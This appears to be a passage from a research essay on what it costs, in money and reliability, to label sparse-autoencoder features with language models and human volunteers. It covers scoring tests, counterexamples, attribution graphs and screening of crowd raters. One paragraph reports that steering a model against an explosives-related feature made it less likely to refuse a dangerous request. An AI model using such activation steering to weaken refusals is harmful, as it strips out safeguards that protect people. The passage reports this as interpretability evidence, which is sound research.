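| A model scores them all as in Neuronpedia's game | $0.24 each (2023) | $240,000 |
| People write a million labels | One minute each, at $12 an hour | $200,000 |
| Crowd workers check 400 labels chosen at random | $2.16 each (2026) | $864 |

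Scoring a label costs far more than writing it, because the scorer reads 100 passages for each label. The $200 figure for writing is probably too low. At the price per token implied by the detection figure, the explainer's 40 examples alone would cost about $440 per million features. But even if writing cost twice as much, it would be a small part of the total.

A million labels at one minute each would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. One minute per label is optimistic. Choi and colleagues' expert spent six hours on 100 neurons, and at that pace a million would take 60,000 hours.

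Checking 400 random labels would show what share of the million are good, to within about five percentage points. That margin accounts for sampling error but not for judges' mistakes. If 80% of the labels are good and the judges get one label in ten wrong, they will approve about 74%.

In their study of image models, Oikarinen and colleagues paid $2.16 for the 540 judgments used to check each label. Workers took about a second per image. Reading a short passage might take six seconds, which would raise the cost of checking 400 labels to about $5,000.

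### What labels cost in 2026

Simple labels are still cheap. In 2026 Marin-Llobet and Ferrando paid $0.0002 for a label that GPT-4o-mini wrote in one attempt, which again comes to $200 per million. For each feature, their agent, which tests and revises its labels, made 13 calls to the same model, took almost three minutes and cost $0.006, or about $6,000 per million.

Stronger models cost much more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate that the agent would cost $0.124 per feature with GPT-5.4, or $124,000 per million. This may be too low, because they paid three times what the same method estimated for GPT-4o-mini. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports a cost of about $0.0235 per feature for a label by GPT-5.2 and a grade by GPT-5 mini.

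The choice of model affects the price much more than the format of the label. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a structured language for labels, similar to regular expressions. Labeling a set of GPT-2 features in this language would cost about $65 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with $54 to $68 for labels in ordinary English. Using GPT-4o for the structured labels would cost $1,088.

Scoring has become cheaper too. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Jev could run the detection test on a million features for about $580, a tenth of the price in the table. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80 with the right labels and 0.50 with shuffled ones, so its answers depended on the labels and not just the passages.

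Specialized features can cost much more. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates that having a language model judge 2,048 features of a protein-structure model would cost roughly $420, or 21 cents each. Judging only features that reappeared in separately trained SAEs would cut the cost to $43, but in the experiment behind these estimates, that filter roughly halved the number of successful finds.

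At $12 an hour, 21 cents buys about a minute of a person's time, so people don't always cost more than a careful machine judgment, though they are much slower. MAIA, the agent for image models, cost Oikarinen and colleagues between $0.65 and $1.16 per neuron with GPT-4o, enough to pay a person for three to six minutes.

### Checking random samples

Untrained people can check a sample of labels if the concepts are simple and several people judge each item. Language models already check every label, but the way software prepares the test passages can reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that a small model trained on Neuronpedia's stored passages without labels scored 83% as high as the same model trained with labels.

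The paper's remedy is to cut passages from longer texts at random points and rerun the test with shuffled labels. Jev's predictions then correlated with the true activations at 0.33 on average when it had the right label and 0.01 when it had a wrong one. Volunteers could take the same test without knowing which labels were shuffled. Their answers would show whether the labels also make sense to people, which a model's score can't establish.

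### Writing counterexamples

One feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-5-mini described it as phrases containing percentages, especially in finance. GPT-5 described it as fixed-rate securities and calculations about their yields and prices. The sentence "Turnout fell by 10%" fits the first label but not the second, so running it through GPT-OSS-20B would help decide between them.

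Writing a sentence that *almost* contains a concept takes no training, and players of the game ran similar tests. In July 2024, EleutherAI considered language models not good at writing these near misses. Agents such as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's now write them routinely.

The quality of these sentences still varies. The agent tested several revised labels for its French feature, including two nearly identical ones that described informal French in discussions of technology. In the test of the first, the feature was much more active on the sentences meant to activate it than on the near misses, but in the test of the second, it was more active on the near misses. Since the labels were so similar, the difference probably came from the test sentences. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that models write less informative tests for features that are abstract or depend on context, and volunteers might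 be most useful for those features.

A good counterexample can also reveal something that every example has in common. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were each specific to one of 15 languages. They had a language model label the features, and its labels for two of the English ones don't mention English. One describes conversation, idioms and filler words, and the other describes numbers, dates and punctuation in formal writing.

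A volunteer who saw only English passages could easily make the same mistake. Andrylie and colleagues identified these features by measuring how often each was active in every language. One French passage would have shown that the label was incomplete, and a model can translate a passage as easily as a person can. The volunteer would contribute the idea of trying one. Nobody appears to have compared how often volunteers find counterexamples that current models miss with how often the models find ones that volunteers miss.

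### Examining the features behind a safety claim

To support a claim about one behavior, researchers need accurate labels only for the features involved. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, relabeled the few features it discusses and treated Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check. Even for this small number of features, a language model wrote the new labels.

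Chen and colleagues propose choosing the important features before labeling anything. Their method estimates how much each feature contributes to a behavior and keeps those with the largest effects. They tested it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". At their price, labeling and grading 1,000 features would cost about $24, so labeling every feature the method keeps is affordable.

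But a short list can leave out much of the explanation. With 50 feature activations per sentence, the best method reproduced only 30% of the model's preference for the right name in Llama 3.2 1B and 34% in Gemma 2 2B. With 200, it reproduced 43% and 55%. Chen and colleagues think people struggle to understand a set of 400 or more. A person could therefore check every label on a manageable list and still not know most of what produced the behavior.

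Models can also run some of the necessary experiments. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked their agent to find a feature connected with explosives. When the agent steered the model against that feature, the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. It still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This is evidence that the feature affects refusals, but a safety claim would need tests on many more prompts.

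Untrained volunteers could write some of those prompts, but they would struggle to judge the claim. That requires knowing what else the experiment might have changed and whether the chosen features account for enough of the behavior. Researchers still have to make that judgment, even when an agent does most of the work.

### Naming features that need expert knowledge

Language models now also write much of the feature descriptions in biology and medicine. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in an SAE for a protein model. The agents linked 1,189 features to catalytic function and 2,984 to sites where other molecules bind. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Google's MedGemma 27B, rather than a clinician, named 100 features from medical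 images.

Experts can contribute through work they have already done. *RumiFold* (2026) labels a protein model's features by comparing them with Swiss-Prot, a protein database that expert curators maintain. A feature gets a label only if its activity matches one of about 9,300 known concepts closely enough. In one SAE, 13.7% of features got a label, compared with 1.1% in an untrained SAE.

The GPT-5 agents labeled every feature, while the Swiss-Prot method labeled about one in seven. Higher coverage doesn't make the agents better, since they could write a plausible description for a feature with no clear meaning, which the Swiss-Prot method would leave unlabeled. But the Swiss-Prot method would also miss a real pattern that no curator had recorded. Biologists could help most by checking the agents' descriptions of features that match nothing in Swiss-Prot.

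Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on the numerical representations that a search system uses for medical questions and documents. Five medical experts used machine-written labels to predict activations, and 27 of their 30 predictions were correct. With so few predictions, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%, but the labels were clearly informative to the experts.

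In one of the paper's examples, the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" activated a feature labeled "pandemic impact". Any volunteer could suspect that this label was too narrow. But the top search result, which used the word "urolithiasis" (kidney stones), activated the "kidney stones" feature. A volunteer who didn't know the word might have reported that correct label as wrong.

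### Annotating attribution graphs

Many features in an attribution graph play similar roles, so researchers sort them into named groups to make the diagram readable. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) say in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that this sorting can take one to two researcher-hours per graph. They had GPT-5 mini do it for 3 to 6 cents on small graphs of about 80 features, and 61 cents on graphs of about 585.

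GPT-5 mini labels each feature from five passages and the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and merges groups that mean the same thing. Patel and colleagues compared its groups with human-made groups on 15 graphs, using two tests with a language model as the judge. In one, the judge read a description of a group and picked which of ten feature labels belonged to it. In the other, it picked the five passages out of ten that activated a feature in the group.

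| Who grouped the features | Picking the right feature label | Picking the right passages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, given the top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Nobody (random groups) | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The model's lead in the first column is weak evidence that its groups are better. The model grouped features by the wording of their labels, and the test in that column gives higher scores to groups whose labels sound alike. People may also have grouped features by their role in the graph. The model and people tied on the passages, which provide a fairer comparison.

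Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A good annotation should include a group for Texas. GPT-5 mini found the intermediate step in 97 graphs and missed it in two, while the last graph didn't contain it. On arithmetic, however, its groups were too coarse to show the model's known mechanism. The method doesn't use each feature's layer or position in the prompt, though a human annotator can.

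Fixed rules can also automate the job, as language models do. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses such rules to group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts, then swaps features between prompts to test whether the groups affect the output as expected.

People may be more useful for deciding which graphs are interesting. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini annotate 1,000 graphs and GPT-5.4 narrow them to ten, then reviewed those ten themselves and found two worth presenting. In one, the prompt described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features about rivers were active although the prompt mentioned no water, and in further tests the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river.

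A volunteer could notice that river features were out of place in a sentence about a highway. Full annotation is harder because it requires knowing how features in different layers pass information to one another. Patel and colleagues didn't test untrained people on either task.

### Keeping contributions reliable

A good record on a crowd platform doesn't guarantee good answers. The workers in Oikarinen and colleagues' study had a 23% error rate, even though they all had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Pooling several people's answers reduces the effect of individual errors.

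Researchers can also mix in items whose answers they know. A label taken from an unrelated feature works well because a careful rater should reject it. With ten yes-or-no test items, raising the pass mark screens out more people who are guessing, but also more careful raters who make a few mistakes.

| Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance that a rater who is right 90% of the time passes |
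|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 5% | 93% |
| 9 out of 10 | 1% | 74% |

The stricter pass mark excludes nearly all guessers but also about a quarter of the good raters. Because volunteers are hard to replace, the lower mark with a few more test items later would probably work better for them.

A contributor who pastes in a language model's answers will usually pass the test items, because the model can answer them correctly. Pasting defeats the purpose of asking people, which is to get judgments that don't share the model's mistakes. Suppose a scorer missed 20 wrong labels, and independent judges would miss four of those. If half the judges pasted answers from a model with the same faults as the scorer, the judges would miss about 12.

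Nobody appears to have measured how often contributors to interpretability projects copy labels from language models. Similar wording is weak evidence of copying, since a person and a model may both write "academic citations" because it is correct. A better test would use features that an experiment has shown popular models label incorrectly. A contributor who keeps making the same errors adds little, even if they didn't copy them.

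The problem matters less when a volunteer contributes a test sentence. Researchers can run the sentence through the model they are studying to see whether the feature is active, and the result is equally valid no matter who wrote the sentence.
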